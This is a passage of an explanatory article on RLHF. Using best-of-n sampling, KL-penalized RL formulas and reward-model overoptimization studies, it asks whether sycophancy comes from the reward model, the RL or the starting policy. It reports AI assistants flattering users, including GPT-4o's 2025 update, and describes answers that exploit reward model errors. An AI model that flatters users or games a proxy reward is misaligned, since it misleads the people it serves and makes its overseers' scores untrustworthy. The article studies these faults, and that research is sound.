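# Best-of-n sampling and optimizer ablations: is the reward model or the reinforcement learning at fault?

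## What does it mean to blame the reward model or the reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of turning a language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. People usually like the resulting answers better, but the assistant can still end up with faults, such as flattering users, which researchers have studied closely. An assistant may flatter because the reward model rewards flattery, because the reinforcement learning went wrong in some way that the scores do not explain, or because it already flattered people before RLHF. Researchers use best-of-n sampling and optimizer ablations to try to tell these explanations apart.

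### The training pipeline

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to do so by training it further on examples of good answers. People write some of these examples and existing models write others, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains for ChatGPT. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The policy at the end of supervised fine-tuning is usually the starting policy for the rest of training.

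Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model to judge summaries of Reddit posts. They collected more than 64,000 comparisons, in each of which a paid labeler read a post and chose the better of two summaries. They then gave the fine-tuned model a new output that produces a single number, the score, and trained it so that the gap between two summaries' scores predicted how likely a labeler was to choose one over the other. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions.

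Reinforcement learning (RL) then changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, as measured by the KL divergence, which the next section explains. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

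During RL, the reward model's score is the only guide to quality, and it is approximate. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve existing summaries with small edits. When an edit shortened the summary, their larger reward model scored the edited version higher in under two-thirds of cases, while human judges chose it about three-quarters of the time. The reward model favored length more than people did. The trained policies wrote longer summaries than the human originals, but labelers also liked somewhat longer summaries, so even in this simple case it takes some work to tell where the habit came from.

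### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user when accuracy calls for correction. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tests for it with famous poems. A user presents John Donne's "Song" as the work of Sylvia Plath and asks for an analysis. The assistant discusses the poem as Plath's, although it names Donne when asked who wrote it. This is sycophancy rather than ignorance because the assistant knows the right answer.

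Users are often right, so Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, count agreement as a fault only when the user's stance is false, and they measure how often a policy endorses such stances. They also say that sycophancy is unusual among the failures of language models because it often grows during training on human preferences, which developers added to make models behave better. This growth is a reason to suspect RLHF, but it doesn't show which part of RLHF is responsible.

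### Three suspects

The reward model is at fault if it scores the bad answer above the good one. In the poem example, it would give the analysis that accepts Plath a higher score than the reply that begins by naming Donne. RL that makes the Plath answer more frequent is then working as intended, and any other method of seeking high scores would also tend to favor that answer. This bias may come from the labelers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates problems with human feedback, the reward model and the policy. For the experiments described here, it is convenient to treat the labelers and the reward model together, because any labeler bias reaches the policy only through the scores.

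The RL is at fault if the trained policy has a fault that the reward model's scores do not favor. In this example, the reward model would rank the reply that names Donne highest, yet the policy would go along with the attribution to Plath more often after training than before. This can happen because RL can itself move a policy away from what the scores favor. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) identifies one cause, the KL penalty. The penalty ties the policy to its starting point, so an answer that the starting policy seldom writes will stay rarer after training than the reward model's preference implies. In the extreme case a minority answer disappears, which the paper calls preference collapse. Whether this counts as a fault depends on the task. On a matter of taste, a developer may want the policy to keep the same split of opinion as the raters,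 but the question of who wrote "Song" has one right answer.

Some cases fall between these two. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model with weaker and weaker penalties. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, labelers liked them less and less while the predicted quality kept rising, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. By the definition above, the reward model is at fault, because it scored bad summaries above good ones. But its scores were serviceable on ordinary summaries, and a gentler optimizer would never have produced the strange ones on which it failed. So a reward model can only be judged over some range of answers, and the optimizer helps determine that range. Shapira and colleagues refer to this problem when they write that earlier evidence does not separate the learned reward, the optimization algorithm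 and "their interaction". They attribute the bias to the reward, arguing that optimization can amplify a bias but does not create one. They derive this for best-of-n sampling and a mathematically perfect version of RL, so an actual training run might still introduce faults of its own.

The starting policy is a third possible cause, and research from 2026 has made it a serious one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three families of open models whose developers had released saved copies from each stage of training. Its three benchmarks cover giving up a correct answer under pressure, echoing the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of their sycophancy score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons,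 by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increases came earlier. On the self-image benchmark, for example, the OLMo 3 model went from 52.9% after pretraining to 83.9% after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 87.9% after preference training.

These figures are limited evidence about RL, because the preference stage in all three families used DPO (direct preference optimization) or a variant of it. DPO adjusts the policy directly from the human comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling of new answers, so the figures don't show what PPO against a sycophantic reward model would have done. One result might implicate RL. OLMo 3 went through a last stage of RL that rewards answers whose correctness a program can check, and over that stage its score on the opinion benchmark rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. A reward for correct answers does not obviously favor agreeing with a user's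 politics. But the same kind of stage changed the Tülu 3 model's score by only 1.5 points, so the OLMo 3 result is weak evidence that RL is at fault.

The starting policy may also be more to blame for some kinds of sycophancy than for others. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Every pretrained model already deferred to a claim in the prompt, as in the poem example. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every later checkpoint. Deference can form very early in pretraining. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which OLMo-2 began to follow a suggested answer within its first few billion tokens.

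A fault in the starting policy may still come from RLHF. When existing models write the examples for supervised fine-tuning, a new model can pick up behaviors that an older model learned from its own reward model. Measuring a fault after each stage of training therefore shows when it appears, but not necessarily where it came from.

### Changing one part at a time

To find the source of a fault in RLHF, an optimizer ablation keeps the starting policy and the reward model but replaces the RL with another way of obtaining high-scoring answers. If the fault appears under both methods, researchers suspect the parts the methods share. If it appears only after RL, they suspect the RL. The complementary experiment keeps the optimizer and replaces the reward model, for instance with a debiased version that no longer favors agreement. Sharma and colleagues ran both experiments in one paper, with the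 reward model behind Anthropic's assistant Claude 2.

When researchers replace RL with another optimizer, they most often use best-of-n sampling, which optimizes against the reward model without any training. The starting policy writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. With n equal to 1, this is just the starting policy. As n grows, the returned answers score higher. The policy's weights never change, so faults that come from updating them cannot occur, and the starting policy could have written every answer the system returns. The method is also called rejection sampling or reranking. A review of the field's statistics, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes it as using the reward model to rerank answers rather than as a training objective, and warns that a larger n also makes it easier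 to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

In an early use of best-of-n sampling, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) tested whether their reward models judged summary quality better than ROUGE, an older automatic measure based on word overlap with a reference summary. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from a fine-tuned model, kept the one that each measure ranked highest, and asked labelers how good it was. Quality stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than with the reward models. The researchers called the method inefficient but valued it because it is simple and depends only on the order of the scores. They also reported that best-of-n and PPO gave summaries of similar quality when the average score was the same, but they did not show the data.

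A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods in *WebGPT*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons, and optimized against it with each method. Human judges preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the starting policy 68% of the time, and the RL-trained policy's answer to one from the starting policy 58% of the time. Applying best-of-n to the RL-trained policy improved little on best-of-n alone, and the researchers left RL out of the models they finally evaluated.

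Nakano and colleagues gave several possible reasons for the ten-point difference. Best-of-64 uses far more computation on each answer. Browsing is unpredictable, and with 64 attempts the system can visit many more websites and judge afterward which visits were useful. The comparisons used to train the reward model came mainly from the starting policy and from best-of-n, so its scores may have been more reliable for those answers than for the ones RL produced. RL also needs careful tuning, unlike best-of-n. Only this last reason is a weakness of RL itself, and the third again involves both the reward model and the optimizer. The size of the gap was also sensitive to tuning, since properly tuning the starting policy had by itself closed much of the difference they first saw between that policy and RL. They measured how much people liked the answers overall. An optimizer can do better on that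 measure and still produce more of a particular fault, so an ablation aimed at sycophancy has to measure sycophancy.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) later made the comparison systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, running RL and best-of-n against the same fixed reward models over a wide range of optimization strengths.

### Why the answer matters

The three diagnoses call for different and expensive repairs. If the reward model is at fault, developers need better feedback or a corrected score. The comparisons for the summarization work took thousands of hours of labelers' time. A new training algorithm would not fix this problem, and a more effective one could make it worse. If the RL is at fault, collecting new comparisons would waste money, and developers need a different training method, a different penalty or an earlier stop. If the starting policy is at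 fault, developers need to look at the text and example answers they chose for the earlier stages. Yang and colleagues conclude that, to the extent that sycophancy comes from those earlier stages, it is due less to the preferences of users and raters than to the decisions of developers.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and promised to change how the company collects and uses feedback. A fuller account in May said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which until then had kept sycophancy in check. This diagnosis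 blames the reward, and the remedy fits it. But OpenAI called it an early assessment, and the account describes no training run that left out only the new signal. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and the company had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse. If memory was the main cause, reweighting the thumbs ratings would not address it.

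## What do best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning do to answers when the reward is fixed?

Before blaming an optimizer, a researcher needs to know what it would do if it worked perfectly. Best-of-n sampling and RL with a KL penalty each have a short formula for this ideal result. On any one prompt, each formula multiplies the starting policy's probability for an answer by a weight that depends only on the answer's score.

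### Best-of-n sampling

Take any answer the starting policy might write, and let U be its reward quantile, the probability that a fresh answer from the starting policy scores no higher. An answer with U = 0.9 scores at least as high as nine answers in ten. For the system to return this answer, one of the n draws has to produce it and the other n − 1 draws all have to score lower. The answer could turn up in any of n positions, and each of the other draws scores lower with probability U. If no two answers tie, best-of-n sampling therefore multiplies the answer's starting probability by

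n × U^(n−1).

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves the same result for general answer spaces. With n = 4, the weight is 4 for the best answer, about 2.9 at the 90th percentile, 0.5 at the median and 0.06 at the 25th percentile. Answers above roughly the 63rd percentile become more common and the rest become rarer. With n = 32, this threshold rises to about the 89th percentile, and median answers almost disappear. The weight never exceeds n, which limits how much best-of-n sampling can raise the probability of an answer that the starting policy almost never writes.

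The KL divergence is the average, over answers from the new policy, of the logarithm of this weight, which is log n + (n−1) log U. The winner's quantile is the largest of n numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of that largest number averages −1/n. The divergence from the starting policy is therefore

log n − (n−1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 0.64 nats at n = 4, 2.50 at n = 32 and 7.32 at n = 4096. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* helps explain these numbers with a simpler method, which keeps drawing answers until one falls in a chosen subset. That method's KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability, so drawing only from the top 1/n of answers would give a divergence of log n. Best-of-n sampling is similar, but its winner sometimes falls below the top 1/n, so its divergence is a little smaller. Because the divergence grows only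 with the logarithm of n, strong optimization requires many samples. OpenAI estimates that reaching 10 nats takes an n of around 60,000.

The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers have treated it as exact. It is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to repeat an answer. Suppose the starting policy chooses between one good answer and one bad answer with equal probability. Best-of-n sampling can at most return the good answer every time, which is a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the starting policy, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. When answers are long and varied, δ is tiny. But for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the researchers found the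 formula loose even at n of about 20. This matters for sycophancy because some tests ask the assistant to reply with only the letter of its choice, so there are few possible answers.

When answers repeat or tie, the exact chance that the winner has a given score is the chance that all n draws score that much or less, minus the chance that they all score less.

Beirami and colleagues also bounded how often a best-of-n answer scores higher under the reward model than a single answer from the starting policy. Among n + 1 independent draws, the single answer has a one in n + 1 chance of scoring highest, so the best-of-n answer wins at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 98.5% for n = 64. The human judges in the WebGPT work chose the best-of-64 answer only 68% of the time. The gap shows that a higher reward score is a weak guarantee that people will prefer an answer. It does not measure the reward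 model's error, because a higher score can reflect an advantage too slight for people to notice or agree on.

As OpenAI explains, an experimenter can use one pool of answers to test every n up to the pool's size, because each subset of n answers is a best-of-n trial. In a pool of four with n = 2, the answer with the highest reward wins three of the six possible pairs, the second wins two, the third wins one and the last wins none. Weighting each answer by its share of wins gives the average quality of best-of-2 answers, or the share of them that flatter the user.

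### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

RL with a KL penalty looks for the policy with the highest value of

(average score) − (1/β) × (KL divergence from the starting policy).

Here β is the optimization pressure, so a large β means a weak penalty. Some papers write β for the penalty instead, which makes their β the inverse of this one. If π₀ is the starting policy and r(y) is the score of answer y, the best possible policy is the tilted policy,

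π_β(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z.

Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Shapira and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives the score as r = (1/β) × [log(π_β/π₀) + log Z]. Put that expression into the objective for an arbitrary policy π, and the objective becomes

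(1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × (KL divergence of π from π_β).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π is the tilted policy and negative otherwise, so no other policy can do as well. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the starting policy as a prior belief, e^(βr) as the evidence and the tilted policy as the posterior. Under this interpretation, RL training approximates the posterior.

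Tilting multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × the difference in their scores). A one-point lead multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 7.4 at β = 2. Because the final odds still depend on the starting odds, a KL penalty can leave an answer rarer than the raters' preferences would warrant.

The tilted policy therefore depends on the size of the gaps between scores, whereas best-of-n sampling depends only on their order. Doubling every score leaves best-of-n sampling unchanged but has the same effect on the tilted policy as doubling β. Best-of-n sampling is also a kind of tilting, with log U in place of the score and n − 1 in place of β. Because log U can't go above zero, answers near the top get about the same weight, however far apart their scores are. A raw score has no such upper limit, so one greatly overrated answer can dominate the tilted policy.

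In practice, RL only approximates the tilted policy, whereas the best-of-n formula describes best-of-n sampling exactly. According to Shapira and colleagues, PPO should come close to the tilted policy when training runs near convergence and the model is flexible enough, but limited capacity and computation hinder this in deployed systems. The tilted-policy formula also sets the probabilities for each prompt separately, while PPO adjusts one set of weights that serves every prompt.

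Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, give a rough idea of how large the shortfall can be. They trained a model with DPO in three runs, updating only a small set of added weights, and measured the improvement with a separate fixed reward model. The gain was about half of what the ideal tilt would have produced at the same KL divergence. PPO is a different algorithm, so its shortfall may differ, but the result is a reason not to use the formula to predict what training will do.

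Variants of best-of-n sampling come closer to the ideal tilted policy than the plain version does. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) chooses randomly among the n draws, favoring higher scores, instead of always choosing the top answer. For a fixed degree of softness, the resulting policy's distance from the tilted policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) draws n from a Poisson distribution and finds that the result has almost the same KL divergence as the tilted policy with the same average score. Without training anything, a researcher could in principle use either variant to see what near-perfect RL would do.

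### When a trait becomes more common

Suppose g equals 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for an answer that corrects it. Under the tilted policy, the average of g is the starting policy's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the original average of g leaves a covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. Shapira and colleagues prove one such result for each method:

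- tilted policy: change in the agreeing share = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z
- best-of-n sampling, with no ties: change in the agreeing share = n × Cov(g, U^(n−1))

Both covariances are taken over the starting policy's answers. They are positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights, so agreement grows if and only if it is overrepresented among the high-scoring answers that the starting policy already writes. The same holds for length, hedging or any other trait. More pressure, meaning a higher β or n, shifts the weight toward the very top of the score range and so narrows what counts as "high-scoring". Over a set of prompts, the average covariance determines whether the trait grows or shrinks overall, though it can grow on some prompts and shrink on others.

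For a trait that is either present or absent, the change under the tilted policy can also be written as

p(1−p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the starting share of agreeing answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among the agreeing and correcting answers. The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 when the starting policy is evenly split, about 0.01 when it agrees one time in a hundred, and zero when it always corrects or always agrees. An assistant that always corrects the user produces no agreeing answers for the optimizer to promote, even if the reward model favors agreement. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a starting policy confident in its own knowledge effectively eliminates the amplification.

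That conclusion holds only if the pressure is limited. The same formula implies that the odds of agreement after tilting are the starting odds multiplied by m₁/m₀. This ratio can grow without bound as β rises, so even a very rare trait can come to dominate if the reward model overrates it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple model in which the starting policy seldom gives a bad answer but the reward model scores bad answers above good ones by a fixed margin. If bad answers start at one in a thousand and the margin is one point, they make up 2% of the tilted policy at β = 3, 13% at β = 5 and 52% at β = 7. An ordinary sample from the starting policy would hardly reveal the problem, because the reward model scores 999 answers in a thousand correctly.

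Best-of-n sampling would reach the same point more slowly. With those numbers, bad answers would make up 6% of the total at n = 64 and half at n of about 700. A larger margin would make the tilted policy go wrong at a lower β but would not affect best-of-n sampling.

Under weak pressure, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in the agreeing share becomes approximately

β × p(1−p) × (reward tilt).

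The reward tilt is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting answers. A positive tilt raises sycophancy and a negative tilt lowers it, for any β below some threshold that the theorem does not specify. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found a positive tilt on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

Best-of-n sampling cannot be applied as lightly as RL, since the smallest step up from n = 1 is n = 2. At n = 2 the system returns an agreeing answer if both draws agree, or if only one does and it outscores the other. The agreeing share is therefore p² + 2p(1−p)W, where p is the chance that a single draw agrees and W is the chance that a random agreeing answer outscores a random correcting one. This share is higher than p when W is above one half. The effect of best-of-2 sampling thus depends on how often agreeing answers outscore correcting ones, while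 the effect of very light RL depends on the average difference in their scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which these effects go in opposite directions. Raters almost always prefer the agreeing answer, but agreeing answers have the lower average score because a few of them lose by a very large margin. Best-of-2 sampling would then increase sycophancy, and the lightest RL would reduce it.

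Choi and colleagues extend the analysis just past the weak-pressure limit, writing the change in average quality as A√d + Bd, where d is the KL divergence from the starting policy. A is √2 times the covariance of quality with the score, divided by the score's standard deviation. B depends mostly on whether quality is above average among answers whose scores are far from the mean in either direction. The derivation also applies to a trait like agreement. If A and B have opposite signs, the initial effect weakens as d grows and may reverse. On human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, the two-term formula predicted gains on new items better than the first term alone.

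The tests covered values of d only up to 0.1 nats, while best-of-2 sampling already moves the policy 0.19 nats by the formula for untied scores. The sign of the reward tilt is a reliable guide only very near the starting policy, and it may be of little help at the amounts of optimization developers use.

### A reversal under pressure

An invented example shows how the direction can change. On a prompt where the user holds a false belief, the starting policy corrects the user with probability 0.6, agrees clumsily with probability 0.3, and agrees charmingly with probability 0.1. The reward model gives every correction a score of 1, every clumsy agreement 0, and every charming agreement 2. It therefore correctly scores three-quarters of the agreeing answers below the corrections, but scores the rest far too high.

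Because many answers tie, the best-of-n shares have to be calculated directly. The winner is charming if at least one of the n draws is charming, which has probability 1 − 0.9^n. It is clumsy only if all n draws are clumsy, which has probability 0.3^n. The agreeing share is the sum, 1 − 0.9^n + 0.3^n. For the tilted policy, the three groups have weights of 1, e^β and e^(2β).

| Method and pressure | Clumsy agreement (score 0) | Correction (score 1) | Charming agreement (score 2) | All agreement |
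|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 30.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| Best-of-n, n = 2 | 9.0% | 72.0% | 19.0% | 28.0% |
| Best-of-n, n = 4 | 0.8% | 64.8% | 34.4% | 35.2% |
| Best-of-n, n = 8 | 0.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| Best-of-n, n = 16 | 0.0% | 18.5% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Tilted, β = 0.55 | 18.3% | 63.4% | 18.3% | 36.6% |
| Tilted, β = 1.10 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Tilted, β = 2 | 2.9% | 43.5% | 53.6% | 56.5% |
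| Tilted, β = 3 | 0.6% | 22.9% | 76.6% | 77.1% |

Agreeing answers average 0.5 points and correcting answers 1 point, so the reward tilt is −0.5. From the tilt alone, a researcher would predict that optimization reduces sycophancy, and at first it does. Both methods begin by removing the clumsy answers, which make up most of the agreeing ones, and corrections replace some of them. Once few clumsy answers remain, both methods favor charming agreement over corrections. The agreeing share falls to a minimum of 28% under best-of-n sampling and about 37% under the tilted policy, then rises past 40% and continues to rise.

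The approximation of Choi and colleagues reproduces this turn. In the example, A is −0.28 and B is 0.55, which gives a low point of 36.4% agreement at 0.07 nats. The tilted policy's actual low point is 36.6% at 0.055 nats. B is positive here because the answers that agree are at both ends of the score range.

In the row for β = 1.10, the charming answers, which the reward model overrates, have tripled, but the agreeing share is back at exactly 40%. A test that counted only agreement would therefore miss this effect of training.

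For a model with three possible answers, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, Beirami and colleagues found that the two methods could produce very different distributions, although both achieved nearly the same win rate for a given KL divergence. So two optimizers can look equally good on an overall measure and still differ in how often they produce a particular fault.

The difference widens if the charming answers score 6 instead of 2. The order of the answers stays the same, so every best-of-n row in the table does too, but the reward tilt is now +0.5. Best-of-2 sampling would still lower sycophancy from 40% to 28%, while perfect RL on the same reward model would raise it at any pressure, reaching 70% at β = 0.5.

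Sycophancy can also rise first and then fall as β increases. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which agreeing answers always score 1, while correcting answers usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. If one correction in a hundred scores 5, the tilted policy grows more sycophantic until β is about 0.64. Sycophancy then declines as the high-scoring corrections become more likely, and it drops below its starting level once β passes about 1.04.

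The same reward model can therefore lower a fault under weak pressure and raise it under strong pressure, even when the optimizer works correctly. In the first version of the example, best-of-4 sampling would have lowered sycophancy from 40% to 35%, while RL at β = 3 would have raised it to 77%. A researcher who saw only these two results might naturally suspect the RL, but both optimizers would have followed their formulas exactly, and best-of-16 sampling would have produced the same rise.

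## Can the two methods be compared at equal optimization pressure?

Suppose a researcher runs best-of-64 sampling and also trains a policy with PPO for 200 steps. These settings can't be compared directly, because n is the number of answers sampled per prompt and a PPO step is an update to the weights. If the trained policy flatters users more, the cause may be a fault in RL itself or only stronger optimization against the same reward model. A fair ablation needs a measure of optimization pressure that applies to both methods.

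The number of steps is a poor measure of optimization pressure, even within RL. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of answer length in RLHF, ran PPO with a KL penalty for 150 to 200 steps. The penalty usually reduced the KL divergence from the starting policy over the second half of training, so a policy can be closer to its starting point at step 200 than at step 100. Researchers usually use the KL divergence itself instead, since they can in principle calculate it for any policy.

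### Overoptimization curves for the two methods

Gao and colleagues needed far more quality judgments than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a large reward model instead. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early assistant. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation.

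They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling in one set of experiments and PPO in another. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. Since the gold reward can score any answer, the researchers could see where the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and they described the gold score with two curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curves are

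- best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (α − βd)
- RL: gold score = d × (α − β log d)

The researchers fitted the constants α and β separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the optimization pressure β of the tilted policy. A larger α means a steeper initial gain, and a larger β means that overoptimization sets in sooner. The researchers found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them. They settled on the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The RL curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting policy.

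The formulas also show how quickly each method loses its gains after the peak. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The RL curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

KL divergence was a useful measure of optimization within each method. The fitted constants changed smoothly with proxy size, and for RL a single value of α fit every size, so only β varied. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

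Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across algorithms. RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the answers and to overoptimize them. They explain that best-of-n sampling searches close to the starting policy, whereas each RL step changes the policy that the previous step produced. Without a penalty, the KL divergence of the RL policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this movement may have nothing to do with the reward, because a policy can change in ways that add KL divergence without raising either score. A small, targeted change can also alter the policy's behavior a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

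The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score. At first RL needed a larger rise in proxy score to achieve the same gold score, but it later reached a higher peak than best-of-n sampling. This agrees with Stiennon and colleagues' earlier remark that the two methods gave summaries of similar quality at the same average score. It also suggests that the proxy's errors caused most of the decline, because a serious fault specific to RL should have kept its gold score below that of best-of-n sampling.

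Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of proxy error. The first is noise. If a proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, the gold score rises on average by only half as much as the proxy score. Such noise slows the improvement but can't reverse it. Since the gold score did fall, they mostly blame the second kind, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

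A KL penalty did not prevent the decline. It raised the proxy score that RL could reach at a given KL divergence, but the gold score at that divergence stayed the same. In effect, the penalty only stopped the run earlier. This result may depend on the settings, which were mostly PPO defaults, and the experiments covered only one kind of task in detail. The gold score may also be an imperfect guide to human judgment, because two reward models may share errors that a reward model and a group of people would not.

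These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave differently. One of the test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had the highest gold score, 0.55. An ablation on a handful of prompts could therefore give results very different from the average.

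You also can't tell from the shape of a curve which optimizer produced it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased, and the RL formula fitted the results well. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well.

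### Preference data and the KL budget

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a proxy more robust but could not find a clean law for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the achievable gain in true quality grows as

√(min(log M, K)).

The formula comes from a simple model in which the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two limits apply to the gain. First, the starting policy picks answers without regard to quality, and a policy within K nats of it can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Minimizing this over t gives a limit of σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about any others. If a fraction p of all answers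 suits a given prompt, the policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM candidates, which lies at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean.

The smaller limit applies. Aouad and colleagues also construct sets of comparisons for which an optimized policy gets within a factor of about √2 of the limit when K and M are large. They conclude that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

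This formula levels off at high K, whereas the curves of Gao and colleagues turn down. The formula levels off because the theory's proxy is the best possible estimate from the data, and optimizing harder against such an estimate does no harm on average. Real proxies give some answers high scores for no good reason. The theory also assumes that learning about one answer reveals nothing about another, but a real reward model is useful because it generalizes. The researchers treat p as a rough stand-in for how well it generalizes.

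In their experiments, the gold reward was a 70-billion-parameter reward model and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and optimized over 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold gain reached at any optimization pressure. With the smallest proxy and best-of-n sampling, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimizer, √(log M) explained between 95% and 99% of the variation.

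The exact form of the law is less certain than these percentages suggest. A curve in log M explained 99.0% of the variation in the first case and fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the smallest proxy learned from noisy labels. The experiments still support the claim that extra data brings slowly diminishing gains. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The experiments mainly test the part of the formula that involves M, because the researchers chose the best pressure separately for each proxy.

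Aouad and colleagues found that the law held for both optimizers they tried, but neither was a trained policy. One was best-of-n sampling. The other, which they call exponential tilting, weighted each of the 8,192 sampled answers in proportion to e^(βr) and averaged the gold scores with those weights. This approximates the tilted policy without updating a model, but it can't produce any answer outside the pool, and its KL divergence from the pool can't exceed log 8,192, or 9.0 nats. The agreement is therefore between two ways of reweighting the same samples. The paper leaves tests with policy training to future work. Its upper limit would apply to a PPO policy in the idealized model, but PPO might stay well below it.

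### How close best-of-n sampling comes to the best possible trade

RL used a lot of KL divergence in the 2022 experiments, which could mean that PPO is wasteful or that best-of-n sampling is unusually efficient. To judge this, both methods can be compared with the theoretical best result that any policy could achieve at a given KL divergence.

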